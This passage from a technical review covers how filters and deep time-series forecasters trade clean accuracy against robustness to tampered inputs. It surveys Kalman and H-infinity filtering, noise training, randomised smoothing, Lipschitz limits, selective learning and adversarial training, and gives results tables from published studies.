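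At each step, the Kalman filter applies A to its previous estimate of the state to predict the new state, then applies M to that prediction to predict the measurement. It multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted measurements by a matrix called the gain and adds the result to the predicted state. The gain is larger when the measurements are precise and the predictions uncertain. If the matrices are known and the noise is normally distributed, no other estimator has a lower mean squared error. To forecast h steps ahead, the user applies A to the latest estimate h times, which also carries forward any error in that estimate.

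This theory is relevant to some deep forecasters. Anand and Pappas prove that, under mild conditions, a simplified Spacetime model can approximate the one-step Kalman predictor as closely as desired.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied an attacker who alters the measurements by a total Euclidean length of at most ε. Over a fixed window, a linear estimator multiplies the list of measurements by some matrix L. If e is the error of the resulting estimate, they prove that

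2ε·E‖Lᵀe‖ + ε²λ₁ ≤ W − C ≤ 2ε·E‖Lᵀe‖ + ε²λ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The bounds differ only in the ε² term, so they nearly agree for small budgets. When the hidden state is a single number, the upper bound is exact and gives the same formula as the toy model.

They then link this gap to observability, which is how well the measurements reveal the state. The observability gramian is the matrix

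G = MᵀM + (MA)ᵀ(MA) + (MA²)ᵀ(MA²) + …

with one term for each measurement. If the system starts in state s and there is no noise, sᵀGs is the sum of the squared measurements. A small eigenvalue of G therefore means that some combination of position and velocity barely affects what the tracker reports. To recover it, the estimator has to amplify small differences between measurements, and it amplifies tampering by the same factor. If two position readings are one second apart, opposite errors of 0.1 m change the estimated velocity by 0.2 m/s. If they are 0.1 seconds apart, the same errors change it by 2 m/s.

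For the ordinary Kalman estimator, the lower bound on the gap rises as G becomes smaller overall with M fixed, and the upper bound falls as the smallest eigenvalue of G rises. Simulations were consistent with this. In a position-and-velocity system, Zhang, Lee and colleagues varied the time step from 0.1 to about 3.2. At short steps, when velocity was hard to observe, an estimator trained against the attack had a much lower worst-case error than the Kalman estimator. This advantage shrank as the step became longer. In a rotating system with one measured coordinate, slowing the rotation reduced the smallest eigenvalue of G from 1.22 to 0.58. Ordinary and worst-case error both rose, and the trade-off between them became more severe.

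However, poorer observability makes an estimator more vulnerable to tampering only up to a point. Vulnerability is greatest when measurements are faint but still precise enough to be useful. Suppose a hidden quantity has variance 1, and a sensor reports c times that quantity plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best estimate multiplies the reading by c/(c² + 0.01), so this factor determines how far a tampered reading moves the estimate. The factor is 0.99 when c = 1 and rises to 5 when c = 0.1, but it returns to 0.99 when c = 0.01, because the reading is then mostly noise and the estimator makes little use of it.

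### H-infinity filters

Control engineers studied worst-case errors long before adversarial training. The Kalman filter minimises the expected error under assumed noise statistics, whereas the H-infinity filter, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, minimises the worst-case error against unknown disturbances. Its designer sets a limit on the ratio

total squared estimation error / total squared disturbance

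and the filter must stay below it for every possible disturbance. The denominator includes errors in the starting state, the process and the measurements, weighted by the designer. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025) notes that the Kalman filter reappears as this limit is relaxed. Work on such filters dates back to at least 1987, the year of a paper by Michael Grimble that *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) cites.

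Strong robustness guarantees can greatly increase average error. In an example from *LMI Optimization Based Multirate Steady-State Kalman Filter Design* (2026), the ordinary Kalman filter scored 18.07 on a measure of average error. Limiting the worst-case ratio to ten times its minimum raised the score by 4%, to 18.71, while limiting it to within 1% of the minimum raised the score by 92%, to 34.65. As in the toy model, the last part of the improvement in robustness increased average error the most.

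A filter designed for random noise plus a limited worst-case disturbance can be less cautious than one designed for the worst case alone. Zhang, Lee and colleagues compared four filters on a simulated system, first with only random noise and then with a sinusoidal sensor drift added. With only random noise, the Kalman filter was the most accurate. With the drift, their adversarially robust filter did substantially better than the Kalman and H-infinity filters, and slightly better than a mixed design whose limit they had tuned for this test. The H-infinity filter was too cautious in both cases. The comparison covers only one system, and the drift repeated every ten steps, the same length as the robust filter's horizon.

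Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extended the analysis to disturbances that also affect the hidden state. Their attacker knows the noise up to the present but not future noise. In one example, a sensor observes the toy process with coefficient 0.9 and reports c times the state plus noise. With the robustness requirement fixed, the robust filter's extra clean error grew as c became smaller. The proven lower bound followed this extra error closely, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high to be useful.

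Robustness to unexpected changes in the system's state can require the opposite response from robustness to tampered readings. In the toy model, defending against a false reading means giving readings less weight. According to *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (2025), an H-infinity filter gives measurements more weight than a Kalman filter does, and lets through more high-frequency noise. This is probably because its guarantee also covers changes in the state, such as a sudden surge in demand, which it can follow only by relying on new readings. A forecaster trained only against tampered inputs may therefore be slower to respond to a real change in conditions.

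### What carries over to deep networks

Several assumptions behind these results fail for deep forecasters. A linear model is equally sensitive everywhere, so a single number, ‖w‖\*, determines how far an attacker can shift the forecast with an input change of a given size. A neural network's sensitivity varies from one window to another, and the size of the weights in each layer does not determine it exactly. Adversarial training is therefore no longer exactly equivalent to a weight penalty, although penalties and added noise can still reduce sensitivity, as the next section discusses for recurrent networks. The training problem is also no longer guaranteed to have a single best solution that standard methods can find, and the developer has to rely on an attack that may miss the most damaging input change.

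The regression results assume independent examples with normally distributed inputs, but context windows overlap, and demand data include holidays, peaks and faults. They also assume that the true rule is linear, so the most accurate model has no unnecessary sensitivity. A trained network, however, may respond to features that do not help it forecast, and removing that response need not reduce accuracy.

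Zhang, Lee and colleagues tested a neural network with two layers of ten neurons. Its trade-off between accuracy and robustness was roughly the same as the linear estimator's, though its true worst-case error may have been higher than measured because their attack on it was approximate. The data came from a linear system with normally distributed noise, for which they expected linear estimators to do well, so the test does not show whether a network could avoid the trade-off on a non-linear series.

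One limit does apply to deep networks that use instance normalisation. As shown earlier, adding a constant to every reading in the window adds the same constant to the forecast, whatever the network has learned. If an attacker may change every reading by up to ε, the forecast can therefore always move by at least ε in the harmful direction, and

W ≥ E[(|e| + ε)²]

In the toy model with ε = 1, adversarial training cannot reduce the normalised forecaster's worst-case error below 3.60 unless the developer also changes the normalisation. The worst-case error is 3.25 for the ordinary one-weight forecaster and 2.93 for the most robust one.

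## What do noise, penalties and smoothing buy, and at what cost?

Developers can make a deep network's forecasts less sensitive to input changes, even though they cannot calculate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness exactly. They can add random noise during training, penalise the network's response to input changes, or average its forecasts over noisy copies of the input window. These methods need no attack algorithm, and in some experiments they also lowered the error on ordinary data.

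### Noise in the training inputs

Suppose a developer adds fresh random noise ξ to a context window each time the model trains on it, and leaves the true future y unchanged. The noise in each reading is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, a one-step forecast changes by about

f(x + ξ) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

To get the training loss, we add f(x) − y to both sides, square, and average over the noise. Each ξᵢ averages to zero, while ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² if i = j and to zero otherwise. To second order in the noise, this leaves

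E[(f(x + ξ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + σ² (f(x) − y) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The sum of squared slopes is a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input. The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative, but *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that developers can ignore it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best f(x) is within order σ² of the average of y for that window. The factor f(x) − y therefore averages to order σ², and the curvature term shrinks to order σ⁴. Training with small noise then gives the same model as training on clean data with the slope penalty.

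For a linear forecaster the curvature is zero, so the formula is exact for noise of any size. The penalty is σ² times the sum of squared weights, which is the ridge regression penalty. In the toy demand model, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a weight of 0.76, the same nearly optimal robust weight that Dohmatob and Scetbon's method gives for ε = 1.

Training with small noise gives much weaker protection against attacks than the size of the noise suggests. Random changes raise the squared error in proportion to σ², whereas an attacker who knows which way the forecast is wrong raises it roughly in proportion to ε. In the toy model, noise training with σ = 0.1 lowers the weight by only 0.002, while minimising worst-case error for ε = 0.1 lowers it by 0.016, about nine times as much. Developers may therefore need training noise considerably larger than the attacks they want to protect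 against.

Larger noise blurs the relation the model learns. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effective training target as the true function convolved with the noise density, or averaged over nearby inputs. Suppose the load on a power line equals demand up to the line's capacity of 100 MW and stays at 100 MW beyond that. If the training demands are evenly spread and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 MW, the model learns to predict about 96 MW when demand is exactly 100 MW. The same averaging would leave a straight stretch of the relation unchanged.

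Noise training also takes longer, because the model needs many more passes over the data to average out the noise. Bishop instead adds the slope penalty directly to the loss. This removes the randomness, but each training step must also calculate how the slopes depend on the parameters.

### Noise in the hidden state

A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time and stores a summary of the past in a list of numbers called its hidden state. A disturbance to this state affects every later step. After 20 steps, about 12% of the disturbance remains if each step multiplies it by 0.9, but it grows almost sevenfold if each step multiplies it by 1.1.

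Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, added noise to the hidden state during training and switched it off afterwards. If ν is the noise level, the average training loss is

E[loss with noise] = loss without noise + (ν²/2)(Q + R) + terms of order ν³

When the noise is equally strong in every direction,

R = Σₘ Δ · tr(ΦₘᵀHΦₘ)

Here Δ is the length of a time step, and the matrix Φₘ describes how a small disturbance at step m changes the final state. It is the product of the state-to-state derivatives of all the steps in between. H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final state, so R measures how much disturbances throughout the sequence raise the loss. Q comes from the curvature of the network and can have either sign. It is of order Δ² while R is of order Δ, so Q is negligible relative to R when the steps are short. The noise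 therefore acts mainly as a penalty on networks that amplify disturbances. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU.

Noise can also stabilise a network while it is being applied. If two copies of a one-number state start slightly apart, the gap between them grows like exp(at) without noise. If both receive the same noise, scaled by each copy's state and a strength s, the gap typically behaves like exp((a − s²/2)t). With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the exponent is −0.025 per unit of time, so the copies converge. Lim and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for whole networks. Noise that does not depend on the state has no such effect, because it moves both copies equally. The bounds do not apply directly to the deployed network, which runs without noise, so any benefit there has to come from what the network learned in training.

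Both experiments involved classification, not forecasting. In one, a network identified handwritten digits from images it read pixel by pixel. In the other, a network separated normal from abnormal heartbeats in recordings from a patient with heart failure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the same design trained with and without noise.

| Task and test input | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
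|---|---|---|
| Digits, unaltered | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Digits, random noise (standard deviation 0.3) | 47.1 | 73.5 |
| Digits, attack of size 0.10 | 58.9 | 86.8 |
| Digits, attack of size 0.15 | 37.1 | 70.6 |
| Heartbeats, unaltered | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Heartbeats, random noise (standard deviation 1.2) | 88.9 | 92.6 |

At the noise levels shown, which Lim and colleagues chose to balance accuracy and robustness, noise improved accuracy on altered inputs with almost no loss on clean ones. More noise reduced clean accuracy. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, so a stronger attack could lower both networks' accuracy further. Robustness also requires giving up less accuracy in classification than it would in forecasting, because the correct label stays the same when a pixel changes slightly.

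A network that damps every disturbance also loses information about earlier inputs, which is a further drawback in forecasting. If each hourly step retains 90% of a change in the network's state, almost nothing remains of a reading from the same hour a week earlier, 168 steps back. Lim and colleagues warn that noise may reduce a network's capacity for long-term memory.

The right amount of noise also varies between tasks. In *Variational Adaptive Noise and Dropout towards Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kobayashi and Murata (2025) made the noise level trainable, along with the rate of dropout, which randomly resets parts of the hidden state to zero. They trained networks to predict a human operator's commands to a robot from its sensor readings in two tasks, wiping a whiteboard and repeatedly turning a table, with ten recordings of about 30 seconds for each task. Over 20 training runs,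 networks with no noise or with a fixed level of 0.01 failed to learn either task properly, while networks that learned both the noise level and the dropout rate had the lowest test error on both tasks. The learned noise and dropout were lower for the whiteboard task, which required longer memory. Kobayashi and Murata did not tune the fixed levels, so the comparison shows that the level matters, but not that learning it is better than a careful search.

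### Forecasts fed back into the model

Many forecasters predict one step ahead and use that prediction as input for the next step. In training they receive true measurements, but in use they soon receive only their own output. Small errors can then take the model into states that never occurred in the training data, where its next error may be larger.

Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, studied this problem with reservoir computing, a cheap way to train a recurrent network. The developer generates a network with random connections, the reservoir, and never changes it. Training fits only the output weights, which takes a single linear regression. In this study the reservoir's state r was a list of 500 numbers that followed the rule

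r(t) = tanh( A·r(t − 1) + B·u(t) + c )

where u(t) is the current measurement and A, B and c are random and fixed. The forecast of the next measurement is V·s(t). The list s(t) contains a constant, the current measurement, the reservoir's state and the squares of its entries, and V is the matrix of output weights.

The system to be forecast was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time:

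∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂p + ∂²u/∂p² + ∂⁴u/∂p⁴ = 0

Here u varies with time t and with position p around a ring, which the researchers divided into 64 points. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. They grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in one Lyapunov time, which here was about 83 time steps. Even an almost perfect model cannot predict the exact state after several Lyapunov times. It can still reproduce the system's long-run statistics, which the researchers call its climate, if its forecasts stay near the attractor, the set of states on which the true system settles.

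A true trajectory stays on the attractor, so ordinary training data contain no examples of how to return to it. Adding noise during training supplies such examples, because the model receives a state slightly off the attractor and has to predict the true next state on it. Wikner and colleagues caution that this explanation is only heuristic, since training happens without feedback.

They also derived a penalty that imitates the noise without any randomness, called linearized multi-noise training (LMNT). It is β times the average over the training data of

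Σₖ ‖ V · ∂s(t)/∂u(t − k) ‖²,  k = 0, 1, 2, 3

LMNT extends Bishop's slope penalty to a model with memory. An error in one measurement stays in the reservoir for several steps, so LMNT adds up the forecast's sensitivity to each of the last four measurements. With only the latest measurement (k = 0), it is the same as the existing Jacobian penalty.

Each model trained on 20,000 steps, or 240 Lyapunov times. The researchers measured how long a forecast's error stayed below 20% of the average distance between two states of the system. They also ran 1,000 forecasts of 192 Lyapunov times each, and at every step compared the model's next state with the one the true equation gives from the same starting point. The table's last column shows this error as a fraction of the system's average change in one step. A forecast counted as stable if this fraction averaged below 1 over the forecast.

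| Training | Stable forecasts | Median accurate period (Lyapunov times) | Median one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 of 1,000 | 0.05 | unbounded |
| Jacobian penalty | 0 of 1,000 | 0.25 | unbounded |
| Ridge penalty | 565 of 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.646 |
| Jacobian and ridge | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2.88 | 0.0092 |
| Noise and ridge | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4.24 | 0.0028 |
| LMNT and ridge | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4.27 | 0.0028 |

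A ridge penalty alone kept just over half of the forecasts stable, and they were accurate for less than one Lyapunov time. It penalises every output weight equally, whether or not that weight makes the forecast sensitive to past measurements. The penalty had to be strong (10⁻⁶) to stabilise even half of the forecasts, but with noise added, a penalty hundreds of millions of times smaller was enough. The noise had a standard deviation only about 0.0002 times that of the data, which is enough to correct the model's own small errors but would offer little protection against the attacks described earlier.

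LMNT's forecasts stayed accurate for 1.4 Lyapunov times longer than those trained with the Jacobian penalty, close to what we would expect from its smaller one-step error. That error was 3.3 times smaller, and errors in a chaotic system grow by a factor of e per Lyapunov time, so they should take ln 3.3, or about 1.2, Lyapunov times longer to reach the same size.

Too much regularisation shortened the time for which forecasts stayed accurate, and the best settings were close to the boundary at which some forecasts became unstable. When Wikner and colleagues raised the LMNT strength from 10^−7.4 to 10^−6, stability depended less on the exact ridge penalty, but forecasts were accurate for a shorter time. With the Jacobian penalty, weakening the ridge penalty could lengthen the typical accurate period, but a few forecasts would eventually diverge. That risk can be acceptable for a short-range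 forecast, which may end before any instability appears, but a climate simulation has to remain stable indefinitely.

Because the best settings are close to instability, the developer has to search for them carefully. This is easier with LMNT than with noise, because changing LMNT's strength only rescales a matrix the developer has already calculated, while changing the noise level means running the reservoir over the training data again. Wikner and colleagues used a small reservoir to make stability difficult to achieve. They report the same conclusions for other systems, including the Lorenz equations. They chose the settings for every method from its results on the test forecasts, so all the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic.

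### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also reduce sensitivity after training. Randomised smoothing takes an existing forecaster and averages its output over noisy copies of the input. Yoon and colleagues adapted it to probabilistic forecasters, which produce random samples of the future:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in the window.
2. Draw one possible future from the forecaster for this noisy window.
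3. Repeat with fresh noise (they used 100 repetitions) and treat the results as samples from the smoothed forecast.

The method comes with a proof that small input changes cannot move the smoothed forecast far. For one step of the horizon, let Gₓ(r) be the probability that the smoothed forecast for window x is at most r. For a small change δ with Euclidean length ‖δ‖, the bound is approximately

W₁(Gₓ, Gₓ₊δ) ≤ (‖δ‖/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(Gₓ(r))) dr

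W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance from the traffic audit, here between the forecast distributions before and after the change. φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the smoothed forecast is itself normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the bound becomes

W₁ ≤ (s/σ) · ‖δ‖

Suppose s = 300 MW and σ = 100 MW. If an attacker changes 100 readings by 1 MW each, the change has length 10 MW and can move the forecast by at most about 30 MW, whichever attack algorithm is used.

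The guarantee limits how far the forecast moves but doesn't ensure that the original forecast was accurate. The formula above applies only to very small changes to the input. Yoon and colleagues also prove a bound for changes of any size, but its constant grows with the square root of the window length.

Smoothing does not change a linear forecaster's average prediction, w·x, or how that prediction responds to tampering, because the noise averages out. It does increase the spread of the samples. If the original forecaster returns a single number, the smoothed forecast has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, and the bound is ‖w‖·‖δ‖, the original sensitivity. Smoothing can therefore help only where a forecaster's response is uneven, for example where it jumps sharply between neighbouring inputs. It also flattens real jumps and bends, as in the power line example.

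### Smoothing and noise training compared

Yoon and colleagues tested noise training and smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent probabilistic forecaster. The noise had a standard deviation of 10% of each reading in noise training and 50% in smoothing, except on electricity data, where smoothing also used 10%. The attacker could change the readings in the input window as long as the square root of the sum of squared relative changes was at most η. With 96 readings, η = 1 allows a change of about 10% in each.

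The table gives the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values, for the last step of the horizon, averaged over ten training runs. M4-Daily is a collection of daily series from a forecasting competition.

| Dataset | Input | Original | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Clean | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange rates | Attacked (η = 1) | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
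| M4-Daily | Clean | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4-Daily | Attacked (η = 1) | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic | Clean | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic | Attacked (η = 1) | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| Electricity | Clean | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | Attacked (η = 1) | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Noise training did better than smoothing in every row. It reduced error under attack by 13% to 44% and also reduced clean error, slightly in some cases and substantially in others. Smoothing reduced error under attack by 9% to 13% on three datasets, but it raised clean error on traffic by 25%. It had almost no effect on electricity, perhaps because the smoothing noise was much smaller there. Adding smoothing to a noise-trained model gave the lowest error under this attack on three of the four datasets, but under weak attacks its traffic forecasts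 were less accurate than those from noise training alone.

Noise training reduced clean error, which surprised Yoon and colleagues. Over the whole horizon, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.018 on exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 on traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity. Bishop's penalty may explain only part of this, because they added noise to the future values in the training data as well as to the past ones.

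Noise training often raised the clean error of the first-step forecast, for example from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates and from 0.018 to 0.027 on M4-Daily. Tomorrow's exchange rate is usually very close to today's, so an accurate forecaster has to follow the last reading closely, and training with 10% noise makes it rely on that reading less. The exact last reading matters less for a forecast a month ahead. Under a weak attack, though, the first-step forecast gained the most from noise training. At η = 0.2, its error on exchange rates fell from 0.068 to 0.019.

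The benefit can also disappear under very strong attacks. On M4-Daily at η = 1.4, the noise-trained model had a larger last-step error than the original (0.493 against 0.442).

In a separate test, Yoon and colleagues added one false reading to the end of the window and measured how much the rest of the forecast changed. When the false reading was twice the true value, noise training reduced the change in the exchange-rate forecast from 15% to 3.6%. But when the added reading was correct, noise training increased the change from 0.3% to 1.2%.

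### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

A developer can also restrict sensitivity through the design of the model. A forecaster's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

for every window x and every change δ. A limit on K is a guarantee for changes of any size and requires no averaging at prediction time. For a linear one-step forecaster and Euclidean changes, K is the length of the list of weights. For a deep network, the usual upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers, and it can be very loose. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no single change passes through all of them at full strength. In their 2022 review of earlier work, Yoon and colleagues wrote that methods which control this constant directly had been limited to networks of moderate size.

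The right limit depends on the series and the horizon. A limit of 0.9 doesn't reduce accuracy in the toy demand model, but it would make a forecaster very inaccurate if it had to extend straight trends 24 hours ahead.

A network's design can matter as much as training it with noise. The network that Lim and colleagues trained without noise was a Lipschitz recurrent network, whose equations give an explicit condition under which disturbances die out. With mild random noise in the digit images, it classified 98.4% correctly, compared with 86.7% and 45.7% for two other designs. Training the Lipschitz network with noise raised accuracy by only half a percentage point at this noise level, but helped much more when the test noise was stronger.

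### Overfitted and well-fitted models

Whether regularisation reduces accuracy depends largely on why the model is sensitive to its inputs. Suppose a linear forecaster has weights of +0.05 or −0.05 on 100 irrelevant readings because its training record was short. If these readings are independent with variance 1, the weights add 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the expected squared error. They also let an attacker who can change every reading by 0.1 move the forecast by 0.5. A penalty that removes these weights lowers both clean and worst-case error. Once only useful weights remain, strengthening the penalty shrinks them and raises clean error.

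In *Noisin*, Dieng, Ranganath and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in two standard text collections. Without noise, one network's error on held-out text began to rise after five passes through the training data, while its training error kept falling. Adding noise to the hidden state prevented this overfitting. On larger networks, noise improved the measure of fit by up to 37% on one collection and 39% on the other compared with no regularisation, but by at most 12% compared with dropout, which already reduces overfitting. Dieng and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that simple weight penalties prevent recurrent networks from learning long-range dependencies, so the type of penalty can matter as much as its strength.

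A developer can find out which case applies by raising the penalty gradually and watching the error on held-out clean data. As long as that error falls, the penalty is removing harmful sensitivity. Past the minimum, further robustness comes with higher error on clean data. The results on exchange rates suggest running this test separately for each step of the horizon, since the same noise level made one-day forecasts worse and 30-day forecasts better.

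### Leaving unpredictable steps out of the loss

Overfitting in forecasters often comes from the training targets. A demand record, for example, contains faults, one-off events and noise, and ordinary training fits the model to all of them. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proposes leaving such time steps out of the loss, identifying them with two tests repeated throughout training.

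One test removes uncertain time steps. Each step, such as nine o'clock on a certain day, is a target in many overlapping windows, so the model predicts its value many times in each pass through the data. If the errors of these predictions vary widely, the method treats the step as noise and skips it.

The other removes anomalies. Skipping every step with a large error would also remove patterns that the model could still learn. The method therefore trains a second, simpler forecaster and subtracts its error from the main model's error at each step. If the main model does badly where the simple one does well, the main model can still improve, so the step stays in the loss. If both do badly, the difference is small and the step is more likely to be an anomaly.

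Selective learning reduced the error of six neural forecasters on eight datasets, with four horizons each, in all 192 cases. The average reduction in MSE was 37.4% for Informer, an early transformer that overfits badly, 8.4% for TimesNet and 6.5% for iTransformer. For PatchTST on electricity data it was only about 1%. We would expect this pattern if the method mainly reduces overfitting. On one of the power transformer datasets, iTransformer's test error began to rise after the third pass through the data under ordinary training, but not under selective learning. Skipping the same share of steps at random gave no improvement, so the benefit depends on which steps are skipped.

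The method also helped when models trained on data from one power transformer and forecast another, lowering MSE by an average of 22.6% in the two hardest pairings. These datasets are closely related, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would help with transfer to an unfamiliar domain.

Some of the gain may come from extra tuning, because the researchers searched for the best share of steps to skip while leaving each model's other settings unchanged. On exchange rates, the anomaly test worked best when it removed 90% of the steps. Removing so many could hurt forecasts of rare events. A heatwave peak may look like an anomaly to both forecasters, yet a grid operator needs to predict it. *Selective Learning* argues that its tests adapt during training, so the model learns common patterns first and attempts rarer ones later. A lower average error does not show whether forecasts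 of peaks improved.

Selective learning also changes only the targets. A faulty reading excluded from the loss still enters later context windows as an input, and the method does not directly limit the model's response to it.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training perturbs the model's parameters instead of its input. If θ is the list of parameters and L the training loss, each update has two steps:

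v̂ = the change v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ that maximises L(θ + v)

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ + v̂)

The method searches for the small change to the parameters that most increases the loss, then updates the original parameters using the gradient at the changed ones. This favours flat regions of the loss, where nearby parameters work almost as well.

In *SAMformer*, Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) investigated why transformers were losing to simple linear forecasters at the time. Their transformers failed even on an artificial problem with a linear solution, and the researchers traced the failure to the attention mechanism. A small transformer with sharpness-aware training avoided the poor solutions. It outperformed the leading methods of early 2024 on standard datasets and matched the largest version of the foundation model Moirai with far fewer parameters. A later transformer forecaster, *PSformer* (2024),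 adopted the same training method.

These gains are in accuracy on ordinary data and may not carry over to altered inputs. For a linear forecaster with squared error, the loss is a symmetric bowl around the most accurate weights. The worst loss within a distance ρ of a set of weights is lowest when those weights are at the bottom of the bowl, so the ideal sharpness-aware solution is the same as the ordinary one. In the toy demand model, the weight stays at 0.9 and the robustness ratio for ε = 1 stays at 3.25, however large ρ is. A loss that is flat in the parameters is therefore not evidence that a forecaster can withstand tampered readings.

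## What does adversarial training do to a forecaster's ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered the error on clean data in six of ten published comparisons on numerical series and raised it in the other four. The largest improvement cut the error by 82%, while the worst result nearly tripled the squared error. Much of this variation comes from how the developers set up the training. Some of the improvements may come mostly from longer training rather than from the attacks.

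### The training loop

Adversarial training approximates the min-max problem from the linear theory by repeating five steps:

1. Draw a batch of context windows x with their true futures y.
2. Attack each window. Start from a zero or random change δ, take K steps of PGD against the current model, and keep δ within the budget.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked windows, with the true futures as targets. The developer may also include the loss on the clean windows.
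4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.
5. Return to step 1 and compute new attacks, because the model has changed.

If λ is the share of clean data, the loss in step 3 is

λ ℓ(f(x), y) + (1 − λ) ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

One attack step takes about as much computation as one parameter update, so a ten-step attack makes each batch take roughly eleven times as much computation. A developer can avoid most of the extra computation by generating all the attacks once, against a model that is already trained. However, the new model then trains on attacks that exploit the old model's weaknesses, which may differ from its own.

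### Choices that affect the cost

The budget matters most in the linear theory, where preparing for larger attacks costs more clean accuracy.

Mixing clean data into the training set reduces this loss of accuracy considerably. With ε = 1, training the toy model only on attacked windows gives a weight of 0.70 and raises clean error by 21%. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked windows gives a weight of 0.78 and raises clean error by 8%, while still achieving 86% of the possible reduction in worst-case error.

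A deep network trained against a weak attack does not learn to resist the most harmful changes to its inputs, because the attack misses them.

The attack also has to account for the model's preprocessing, because otherwise training would teach the model to handle inputs it can never receive. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The network classifies windows of sensor readings to help operators align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. Like many forecasters, it first rescales each window by instance normalisation. When the researchers attacked the rescaled windows directly, only 9.5% of test windows withstood the attack. But most of the successful attacks produced windows that no sensor readings could yield after rescaling.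 Once the researchers excluded these impossible attacks, 76.7% of windows withstood the attack.

Fink and colleagues found that adversarial training gave better accuracy, both with and without attacks, when it started from a trained model rather than from scratch, though they give no figures for this comparison.

Fine-tuning can still make a forecaster much less accurate on clean data. *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) continued training TimesNet, a neural forecaster, on cash-demand data with anomalies that affected both past and future values. Its MAE on such anomalies fell from 0.369 to 0.289, but its MAE on clean data rose from 0.232 to 0.504. The model did not improve on anomalies that affected only the past, which are closer to faults and attacks. The paper's own method also trains the model to distinguish anomalies that affect the future from those that don't.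 This kept the MAE on clean data at 0.231, but reduced the MAE on anomalies that affected both past and future only to 0.357.

### Four studies of numerical series

Liu and colleagues, who attacked DeepVAR's forecast of one series by altering others, also trained DeepVAR to resist such attacks. They trained a second network to generate the changes instead of running PGD on every window. For each series, this attacker network sets the probability of altering it and the mean and variance of the random changes. Training alternates between updating the attacker to increase the forecaster's squared error and updating the forecaster to make the true future more probable given the altered input.

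In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta used recurrent networks to predict a household's daily power use and the number of days until a hard disk fails. They trained the networks on the clean data plus attacked copies of the training windows, made with several perturbation budgets.

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Zhang and two co-authors (2023) forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile phone base stations in Milan, using a recurrent network that takes the volumes from one, two and 24 hours earlier. They computed attacks on this network, then trained a second copy of it only on the attacked windows.

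Anand and Pappas fine-tuned the state-space forecaster Spacetime on attacked windows. They limited the attack by whether a detector would notice it, rather than by the size of the changes, so the attack stops just before the detector raises an alarm. The detector is a small network that compresses and reconstructs each window, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor.

The table shows the errors before and after adversarial training. The weighted quantile loss scores a whole predicted distribution, and root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE. The attacks and units differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

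| Study | Data | Measure | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Road traffic | Quantile loss | 0.228 → 0.184 | 0.464 → 0.197 |
| Liu and colleagues | Electricity | Quantile loss | 0.285 → 0.215 | 0.828 → 0.750 |
| Liu and colleagues | Taxi rides | Quantile loss | 1.214 → 1.045 | 2.561 → 2.237 |
| Liu and colleagues | Wikipedia page views | Quantile loss | 0.165 → 0.233 | 0.628 → 0.219 |
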